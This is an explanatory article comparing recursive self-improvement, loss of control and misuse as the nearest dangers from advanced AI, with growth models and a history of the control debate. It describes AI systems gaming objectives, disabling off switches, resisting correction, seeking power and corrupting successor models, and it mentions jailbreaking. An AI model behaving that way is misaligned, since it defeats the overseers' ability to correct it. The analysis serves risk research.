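# Whether self-improving AI, loss of control or misuse is the nearest danger from advanced AI

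## The three dangers and what it means for one to be nearer

Researchers, company executives and officials who expect serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence disagree about which harm is closest. Some point to AI systems that help to build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Others point to the control problem, which is the difficulty of keeping capable systems acting as people intend. A third group points to misuse, where people deliberately use a working system to cause harm. The disagreement matters in practice because each answer would mean devoting limited money, staff and political attention to different work. It is hard to settle, partly because the three dangers are different kinds of thing and partly because "imminent" can mean several things.

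### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones, with humans contributing less and less. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, from scratch. The AI did so from a single general instruction. When Conitzer then asked it to improve the result, it tested a range of changes, apparently with some success. The new model was still far weaker than the AI that built it, so this was not full RSI, which would require the new model to be better than its maker at building AI.

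Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in RSI is supposed to be and calls the whole concept speculative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats RSI as a feedback process in technological development, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware can together form the loop, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. By that standard, a laboratory where AI writes most of the code has not yet shown RSI, because the extra code may not improve the next system's ability to do research.

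People also draw the boundary of RSI in different places. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves it in *When AI builds itself* (2026) for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." RSI has therefore begun by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's, though the two may agree on every fact. Conitzer ran into the same ambiguity in October 2026, in a working group at a meeting organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group was supposed to list the conditions under which RSI would be acceptable, but soon had to ask whether it still counts as RSI if humans carry out some of the steps, or if they only supply hardware and approve proposals.

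An intelligence explosion is RSI in which each round of improvement comes faster than the last, so that capability rises very steeply. Ten rounds of twelve months each take ten years, but if the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits inside two years. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and expects a very steep rise to end once developers can no longer shorten it. RSI need not lead to an explosion, since Ord's definition also covers cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

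### The control problem

The control problem is how to make capable AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, and how to correct or stop them when they do not. It is easiest to see with an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Suppose a laptop's owner asks an agent to free up space, and it deletes the only copies of the family photographs because they are the largest files. The agent followed the instruction but did not do what the owner intended. The control problem also includes whether the owner can stop the deletion partway and recover the files.

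Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, describes two ways it can arise. The stated goal may be a poor stand-in for the real one, as with the laptop, or the system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. As an example of the second, the report cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

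Loss of control is a possible outcome in which AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible and nobody can reliably correct or stop them any longer. The deleted photographs do not qualify, but what does is disputed. Bengio and colleagues include only cases with no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers only to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which leaves open whether they might regain it.

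*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition of loss of control in the literature and instead proposed three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm but people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Someone who counts deviations can already point to incidents in 2026 in which agents overstepped their limits, and so will give a very different date for loss of control from someone who means only the strict kind, which has never happened.

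People could lose control of AI even if no system were hostile. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases in which an AI system intentionally seeks to undermine human control from accidental ones. In an accidental case, for instance, many systems might interact too fast for people to intervene, or a society might come to depend on AI so heavily that it could not collectively decide to switch it off. Stix and colleagues add that a malfunction could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved misalignment.

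### Misuse

Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm and the system does what they ask. For example, a fraudster might get a chatbot to write a convincing message that appears to come from the victim's bank. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, though they found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. More serious possibilities include attacks on computer systems and help with biological weapons. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons.

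A fraudster could write the letter without a chatbot, so people who study misuse try to measure how much the AI system adds to a person's ability to do harm, beyond what other available tools provide.

### A process, a difficulty and a class of acts

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process, the control problem is an unsolved difficulty, and misuse is a class of acts, so "near" could mean something different for each.

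Recursive self-improvement (RSI) may run for some time before it hurts anybody. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, an explainer for the news site Axios, notes that reaching the RSI threshold is not a danger in itself. The fear is of what follows if humans lack control at that stage. The control problem already exists, but loss of control is an event that might happen later. Misuse is already happening, so a forecast about it has to concern scale, such as when it will kill a certain number of people or do a certain amount of damage. Comparing "RSI by 2028" with "misuse today" therefore means comparing the start of a process with harm that has already occurred.

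The dangers also overlap. The best-known link is that RSI could lead to loss of control, and Anthropic accepts that full RSI might make this more likely. Ord gives several reasons. Faster progress in AI capabilities could outrun safety research and society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between successive models would remove the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. And a single misaligned AI, used to develop its successors, could deliberately corrupt all of them. The European code goes further and lists self-improvement, alongside misalignment, as a possible source of loss-of-control risk. Under its definition, the same event could support both those who think self-improvement is the nearest danger and those who think loss of control is.

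RSI could also make misuse worse. Anthropic expects that organisations with largely automated AI development would become far more productive, and that others could use the same abilities for mass surveillance or individually tailored manipulation. Misuse can also happen without the developer's consent. A thief may steal a model, or a user may talk a weakly guarded one past its safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. The system then does what the thief or user wants, so the failure is in the developer's security rather than the system's alignment.

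Bengio and colleagues raise the hardest case to classify, in which a person instructs an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less of it. Here misuse leads to loss of control, so which danger came first depends on whether the case is classified by its cause or its outcome.

### Four meanings of "imminent"

An older argument in AI ethics was similarly confused. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers used the labels "near-term" and "long-term" to mix up several things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. They give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. As Allan Dafoe and Stuart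 Russell replied at the time, Bostrom's argument, which was about stakes and preparation, had never assumed that they would come soon.

"More imminent" hides at least four questions in the present dispute:

1. Which harm starts first?
2. Which harm is likelier in a given year?
3. Which harm would be worst?
4. Which harm needs preparation to begin soonest?

The first question has a trivial answer if any harm counts, because AI-assisted fraud is already common and well documented. It becomes a real question only when the parties set a threshold of harm and apply it to every danger.

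The danger that is more likely in the next year may not be the one that is more likely to happen first. In an invented example, two dangers do not affect each other. One has a steady 10 per cent chance of happening each year. The other cannot happen for two years, and after that has a 50 per cent chance each year. The steady danger is more likely in each of the first two years, but there is an 81 per cent chance that it will not have happened by the end of the second. From then on, the other danger is five times as likely in any year. Overall, the later danger happens first in about 66 per cent of cases and the steady one in about 26 per cent. In the rest, both happen in the same year.

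The third question concerns severity, which is separate from timing. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, with some experts taking human extinction seriously and others finding such outcomes implausible. A person can consistently expect misuse to do serious harm first and still spend a career on loss of control. People also use the word "urgent" loosely, as the FAR.AI meeting shows. Conitzer reports that RSI seemed to those present the most urgent development to address. But Conitzer also thinks there is less direct evidence for RSI than for the risk that AI poses to cybersecurity, so "urgent" cannot simply have meant "best supported by evidence" at that meeting.

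The fourth question is about lead time, and its answer can reverse the order of arrival. The following figures are purely illustrative.

| | Expected arrival | Time needed to prepare | Latest time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | in 6 months | 3 months | in 3 months |
| Harm B | in 24 months | 30 months | 6 months ago |

The last column is the arrival time minus the preparation time. Harm A arrives a year and a half sooner than Harm B, but work on it can wait another three months. The deadline for starting work on Harm B has already passed. If that work starts today, it will finish in month 30, six months too late.

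This doesn't mean that everyone should drop A and work on B. With two teams, B's should start now and A's within three months. If there is only one team and it can do only one job at a time, it makes sense to deal with A first, unless B is far worse. B's defences would then be nine months late instead of six, but starting with B would leave A with no defence at all. The example also doesn't imply that A is misuse and B is loss of control. Defences against a biological attack might take years to build, while a company can withdraw an agent's access to its servers in an afternoon.

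Real lead times are also much harder to know than these. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives reasons for and against working early on existential risks, which are those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. People see distant threats poorly, so early work on a specific danger may go into the wrong problem. Ord thought it quite plausible that such work was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. But some research has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage must wait for the one before, and hiring more people at the end will not make up the time. Ord felt least sure of this factor. A thirty-month lead time is a strong reason to start now if most of the work must be done in sequence and somebody knows what the first stage should be. Otherwise, it is a much weaker reason.

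### The three positions

People who consider recursive self-improvement the nearest danger watch AI's growing role in AI research most closely. They argue that once AI can improve itself with little human input, its capabilities could outpace every effort to test, govern or defend against it, and the dangers of loss of control and misuse would grow as well.

People who consider loss of control the nearest danger think it does not require a self-improvement loop. Developers cannot reliably make capable systems do what they intend, and on this view an agent with enough skill and access could escape correction without first improving itself or its successors.

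The case for misuse as the nearest danger is that some people already want to do harm, and they have capable AI tools now or will have them soon. The tools only need to work as designed for these people to misuse them, so the first very serious harm will probably be deliberate.

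## 1965 to 2013: self-improvement as the reason control would be urgent

The oldest of the three positions is that self-improvement would make control urgent. If AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, people would have little time to notice and correct a mistake, so they would need to solve the control problem before the improvement began. I. J. Good made the core argument in 1965. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later turned it into a question about returns on investment, and the economist Robin Hanson rejected a central part of Yudkowsky's answer. Economists have since modeled the process mathematically, which makes it possible to test several of the objections.

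### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. The argument fills one paragraph of Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
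4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow almost directly from the definition. The problem is the move from step 4 to step 5. Ord notes that Good left step 4 implicit, and even when stated, it leaves open how much better each new machine would be. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 per cent better, which builds one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than the one that built it, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

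Good's conclusion therefore needs a further premise about the size of the gains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) takes one from the philosopher David Chalmers, who called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

Good also wrote, in a sentence that Gizmodo reprints in full, that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Six years earlier, Good had written that such an explosion might end in utopia or in human extermination, and that it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good still favored building such a machine, and the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival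 depends on building one early.

### Returns on thinking

In a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley where he worked, Yudkowsky replaced Good's "unquestionably" with a quantity that somebody might in principle estimate, the return on "cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its thinking to get better algorithms or more computing power, then uses the added capacity to make further improvements. The process continues only if each round produces enough to sustain the next.

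Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear pile, in which a neutron splits an atom and releases more neutrons. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in this way. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. The report sketches three futures for AI along the same lines:

- With k well below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that reinvests its gains gets less and less back.
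- With k slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- With k far above 1 and quick reinvestment, one AI rewrites its own software, rents or steals more hardware, and leaves everybody else behind.

Yudkowsky defended the last of these, mainly from human evolution. Evolving *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as evolving *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, so better brains do not seem to have become drastically harder to find. Natural selection also worked from outside, at a fairly steady pressure, and could not use the new brains to search for the next improvement, whereas an AI could use its own intelligence to do so. Humans have used the gains from farming, science and computing for many things, but never to speed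 up their neurons or enlarge their brains.

The fossil evidence is indirect because it bears on how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains. Yudkowsky has to argue separately that engineers would find the same improvements no harder. He conceded that the model made only vague, qualitative predictions, and posed the rest as an open problem for economists.

Yudkowsky also thought that Good had set the starting point far too high, because an AI that was very good at computer science could begin the process while still being poor at other things, such as charming people. He put the upper limit for the starting point at a machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in parallel, and guessed that an explosion would start well before that. He also predicted that a self-improving AI without outside help would either get stuck or break through into rapid growth,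 with only a narrow band between the two. That prediction has had no clean test, because AI companies in 2026 use AI for research alongside thousands of people, who provide outside help.

### Why a fast explosion would leave one chance

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Its neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The level grew this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of by-products. Yudkowsky points out that if the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. If an operator hesitated for ten seconds, the level would rise by about 6 per cent in the slow reaction but double a hundred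 times in the fast one. Fermi was safe because he understood the physics beforehand, and nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems improve.

Engineers usually make things safe by letting early versions fail and fixing the next ones. That method works only if the failed version is too weak to prevent the repair. In a fast intelligence explosion, an AI with a fault in its goals that did no harm on Monday could be far more capable by the end of the week and still have the fault. It would also have reasons to resist correction, because whatever its goal is, it would probably achieve more of it by acquiring resources and keeping the goal unchanged. This claim is known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Other AI projects could not step in either. Yudkowsky argues that a sharp rise in capability could allow the leader to shut down a rival only seven days behind.

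On this account, giving an AI almost the right values would not help much. Yudkowsky compares human values to a phone number, where dialling nine-tenths of the digits correctly does not reach somebody who is 90 per cent similar. The report concludes that "we probably only get one chance" to build something smarter than humans that cares about the same future they do.

In this argument, self-improvement comes first and loss of control follows closely, so the work on control has to finish before either begins. The argument gives no date, and Yudkowsky writes that people probably cannot know when an explosion would happen. The length of the critical period is also uncertain, and the report allows for "months or years, or days or seconds". If it lasted years, people might get several chances to catch a fault, unless control was hard for reasons unrelated to speed. The argument was still persuasive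 enough to organise an institution around. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, existed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion.

### Hanson's objection: many small contributions

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints blog posts, starting from November 2008, in which the two argued about whether one project could ever improve itself past everybody else. Hanson doubted it. He began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that tools do improve one another in this way and that such cycles drive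 growth, but he argued that the cycles usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. Engelbart saw very early what such tools would look like, and in 1968 his team publicly demonstrated a computer mouse, videoconferencing, email and linked text. The team did not take over anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software in advance would have changed the outcome, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which a large community of builders and users accumulates over time.

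Hanson listed factors that decide how far a winner can pull ahead. A firm that buys parts from others passes some of its gains to them. Rivals also copy what they can see, which is easier if they all share technical standards. He thought farming and industry had spread among many groups mainly because information leaked more easily by then, whereas one early form of life had wiped out all trace of any other.

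Yudkowsky replied that the work of Engelbart's team did too little to improve the team's own abilities, because better software did not give anyone a better brain. The 2013 report adds that the richest country does not keep pulling further ahead, because its knowledge crosses borders, whereas early humans did keep pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because none of their genetic improvements reached the chimpanzees. Whether an AI company would pull ahead as early humans did depends on how well it keeps its secrets and on whether rivals could use them. Yudkowsky moved some way towards Hanson's view on this point after seeing chess programs improve faster once their developers shared the code.

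By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected the world economy to double in somewhere between a month and a year once machines could do human work. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how concentrated that growth would be, which matters for control. If progress comes from thousands of firms, faulty systems will appear in different places at different times, and a failure in one of them need not be final. But Yudkowsky warned that human brains could not install the new algorithms, so people might be left out even if AI systems shared the explosion. Somebody would still have to solve the control problem before the whole population of AI systems took off.

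### The growth model

Economists now usually write the question in terms of software. Let A stand for how effective AI software is, so that doubling A means getting the same performance from half the computing power. Let R stand for all the research effort that has ever gone into it. The model has two parts:

- A = R^r. The exponent r is the return to research, or the number of times A doubles when R doubles once.
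- Once AI does the research, R grows at a rate proportional to A. Software that is twice as effective runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

Progress speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the amount of research needed to double A. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, because the easier ideas have already been found, but the AI workforce is also twice as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter when r is above 1 and longer when r is below 1.

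The table starts each case with a first doubling of 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2, 3.0 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 75 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3, 39.4 | 53 years |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. With r at 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into about 41 months. With r at 1.2, they fit into about 110 months. With r at 0.7, the software keeps improving, but the boost from automation fades. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The model matters because it might fit well for a while, over a very large rise in capability, before other factors dominate.

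Ord's paper defines r differently, as the power in an equation where the growth of A equals a constant times A raised to that power. Ord's r equals 2 − 1/r in the notation used here, and in both notations the threshold between fading and explosive growth is exactly 1.

The model also bears on the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. If two companies follow the same path with r at 2, and one is three months behind and can't copy anything, the leader's software is 16 per cent better than its rival's at the start. It is twice as good after the leader's fifth doubling and about 11 times as good after the tenth. With r below 1, the advantage from a three-month lead would shrink over time. The single winner Yudkowsky described therefore depends on a high return to research as well as on secrecy. The leaks Hanson described would shrink the gap in either case.

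Ord raises a more basic doubt about what A measures. The model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but a million copies of a mediocre researcher are not equivalent to a genius. Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Nobody has yet modelled that process properly.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The model already includes the most familiar objection, that research runs into diminishing returns, since r would be infinite if ideas never got harder to find. The economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies most of this work, separated two effects. "Fishing out" means later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. "Stepping on toes" means two researchers working at the same time achieve less than twice as much as one, because they duplicate each other's work. Jones gave the first effect a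 strength β. The second has an exponent λ, which is 1 if there is no duplication and lower otherwise. The return to research r is then λ ÷ β, so explosive growth requires λ to be larger than β.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed an ever larger research effort. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms have similar findings. This is good evidence against a version of Good's argument in which better technology alone makes the next improvement easier. The main question remains open because automation would do something that was not possible in any earlier industry: increase the number of researchers with every improvement in the technology.

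METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that buying more effort from the same AI is currently a weak way to accelerate progress. But the explosion argument depends on better AIs, and the test does not measure what they would find.

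AI may also be good at only some of the research. Suppose that training a model involves two equally costly processes, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half and then stops falling, however much better the AI gets at that process. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They think that, in the near term, acceleration is likelier in abilities that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in all abilities at once. A system that improved only in those would be a poor fit for Yudkowsky's scenario, which relies on an AI that can outmanoeuvre people in the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues add, though, that a narrow system might happen to find a way of learning that carries over to everything else.

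### Limited compute

AI research needs chips as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, with the rest going on experiments. If the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling the AI workforce may not double the amount of useful research.

A small change adds this to the model. Research effort now grows in proportion to A raised to a power s, where s is 1 if only AI labour matters and 0 if chips are the only limit. Growth is then explosive if r × s is above 1. If s is one half, r has to exceed 2, so the case with r at 1.2 changes from explosive growth to a fading boost in which each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last. If s is 0, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last even when r is 2.

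The objection therefore decides the matter if s is low, but nobody knows whether s is low. Two of the researchers behind the paper had earlier tried to estimate how well AI companies can substitute researchers for chips, using changes in the relative price of the two, but their results were inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Some advances may therefore help only when developers also scale up their hardware, in which case a company with fixed hardware would eventually stall. They reply that researchers looked for large-scale methods because they expected more chips each year. An AI working with a fixed supply might look for, and find, methods that suit smaller training runs.

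The supply of chips can also grow. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which train more capable AI. This is already happening at individual companies. But this loop is slower than rewriting software, and it is limited by power, capital and local opposition. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

### Experiments that take fixed time

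Some steps in research cannot go faster, however clever the researcher is. A training run takes weeks, and a new chip factory takes years. The equations above leave out these delays because they model improvement as continuous. Ord models it as a series of cycles. He proves that, however large the gain from each cycle, capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the cycles shrink towards zero length fast enough for infinitely many to fit before that date.

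Ord expects the cycles to stop shrinking because the important ones take a long time. A successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades to design, and a better main training stage takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes the model capable, so the quick gains would soon run out.

Suppose each doubling takes one cycle and no cycle can be shorter than three months. With r at 2, the first five doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, as before. After that, every doubling takes three months. The curve no longer goes to infinity, but the software becomes 16 times as effective every year until it reaches some other limit. The fixed time that experiments take is therefore a good objection to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 toy model, in which each doubling of computing speed takes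 half as long as the last, without limit. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that progress could become too fast to supervise.

### Estimates of r

Ord gives no estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues put it at roughly 1 by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has tripled each year, according to a 2024 estimate, and the numbers of staff and chips have very roughly tripled each year too. That places r almost exactly on the threshold of the simple model, and the estimate is too rough to show which side it is on.

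Their full test multiplies r by how strongly capability responds to better software and by how strongly research effort responds to capability. The simple model assumes that the product of these two quantities is 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. They find usable data for the first quantity but almost none for the second, so they calculate how large the second would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade would have had to make the company's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

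For comparison, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported after a 16-point rise, or about 9 per cent per point. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Reaching 15 per cent per point would have required about a ninefold gain from the same rise. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

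That conclusion depends heavily on r. The paper collects growth rates for software efficiency that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only the main stage of training and others cover everything. If research effort triples each year, the lowest rate gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest gives about 2.1. At 2.1, the required gain per point falls from 15 per cent to about 7, so the 9 per cent figure is enough. But research effort may be growing much faster than in 2024, since companies now use far more computing power on AI coders, and that would lower r. The finding that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining is the best available reading of poor data, and one better measurement could reverse it.

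Ord shows that whether growth runs away depends on how returns behave throughout the whole process, so even better data covering a limited stretch of it could not confirm or exclude an explosion. A capability that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after would look explosive, but if the pattern continued, it would never reach infinity in a finite time.

However, much of the worry about control does not depend on r being above 1. While r determines how the length of each doubling changes, the first doubling's length depends on the size of the automated workforce. If that workforce were large enough to finish the first doubling in one month instead of twelve, then even with r at 0.7 the software would become 32 times as effective in about ten months, before the slowdown became severe. Ord makes a similar point about a tenfold speed-up with no explosion,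 which would produce a decade of progress each year and leave people a tenth of the time to find and fix what went wrong.

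## 2014 to 2022: the control problem without an intelligence explosion

Writers from Good to Yudkowsky argued that control was urgent because self-improvement would be fast. Anyone who found an intelligence explosion implausible could therefore dismiss the whole danger. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, the machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2015) complained that sceptics often did this. She thought an explosion was relatively likely, but she would expect general AI, meaning AI that can do most tasks humans can, to threaten humanity's survival even if she were certain that an explosion was impossible.

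Four other works from these years made the case for a control problem less dependent on self-improvement: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014); the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019); Drexler's report for an Oxford research institute, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019); and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). They kept different parts of the older argument.

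| Author | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A very fast rise to superintelligence as a serious possibility | Self-improvement as part of what the control problem means |
| Krakovna | The view that an explosion is fairly likely | The view that the danger depends on one |
| Russell | The warning that an explosion would leave no time to solve control | An explosion as a premise |
| Drexler | Fast, recursive improvement of AI technology | The single agent that rewrites itself |
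| Christiano | AI systems that seek influence and escape correction | The single system that takes its creators by surprise |

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), by the economist Joshua Gans, quotes Bostrom's definition of the control problem as the problem a project faces in ensuring that the superintelligence it is building will not harm the project's interests. This definition applies whether the machine becomes superintelligent through an intelligence explosion or through decades of ordinary engineering.

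### The argument in four steps

Suppose a hospital group gives an AI system the job of cutting waiting times.

1. People specify objectives imperfectly. The group counts waiting time from the day a patient joins the list, so the system can improve its score by making the list harder to join.
2. Most goals give a system a reason to keep its resources and stay switched on. The recorded times would rise if managers turned the system off, so preventing that would serve its goal.
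3. Capable systems get wide access. The figures look good, so the group lets the system run staffing and patient records as well.
4. Errors become hard to reverse. When somebody finally finds the patients who never got onto the list, the staff who ran the old booking system have left, and switching off the new one would stop all surgery.

The system in this example never redesigns itself or builds a successor. Human engineers could have given it all the skill it needs.

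There is strong evidence that people specify objectives badly. Krakovna cites an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it produced a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. The legal scholar Peter Salib gives another case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Researchers penalised AI players for dying in video games, and the players learned to crash the game when they were about to lose. The AI company DeepMind keeps a list of such cases, which had 83 entries when Salib wrote.

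Even when the objective is good, a system may learn a different one, as the agent that ignored the moved coin did. None of these systems improved itself, and none did serious harm. The cases are good evidence that mismatches are common, but they do not show that a mismatch in a stronger system would be a disaster.

### Reasons to stay switched on

Russell illustrates the second step with a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable robot would disable its off switch, even without an instinct for survival. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had said that AI systems would not try to preserve themselves unless people built in that instinct. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article adapted from the book, Russell replied that self-preservation would appear anyway,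 as a subgoal of whatever objective people did build in.

This step is the most disputed of the four, and careful versions of it are conditional. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the case into six premises and says that agents with problematic objectives would "plausibly" have incentives to seek power over humans. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), likewise presents dangerous power-seeking as likely only under certain assumptions.

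Drexler rejects one of those assumptions, that a very capable system must have open-ended goals. A translation program turns one text into another and then stops. It might use superhuman knowledge of law and chemistry, but nothing that happens after the last sentence affects how well it did the job, so it would gain nothing from money, copies of itself or a disabled off switch. Drexler therefore expects advanced AI to be many bounded services, including one that develops new services. AI would still speed up AI research, since research consists of tasks that AI can take over one at a time, but the improvement would be spread across many tools.

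Bostrom had argued that an AI might not stop even if its goal was limited. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be completely sure that it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. This is a good point about goals that concern the state of the world, but it does not apply to a translation task, which ends when the output appears.

The second step is therefore true of some designs and false of others, so much depends on which designs people choose. Drexler thought that self-transforming agents would offer little that services could not. Companies have since begun selling agents that use tools to work through long tasks, and these don't fit either description neatly. Such an agent has a bounded job, as Drexler recommended, but the job may last hours or days, and shutting the agent down halfway through would prevent it from finishing.

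### How access grows and errors become permanent

How much access an AI has depends mainly on what people decide to give it. Russell describes how airlines first used computers to help construct flight schedules, then to assign crews and book seats, and later to reroute planes and rebook passengers after disruptions. Each change was sensible, but on 3 April 2018 a single computer fault significantly delayed or cancelled about 15,000 flights in Europe. Researchers could keep a powerful AI off the internet, but Krakovna expected many to skip such precautions because they would be inconvenient.

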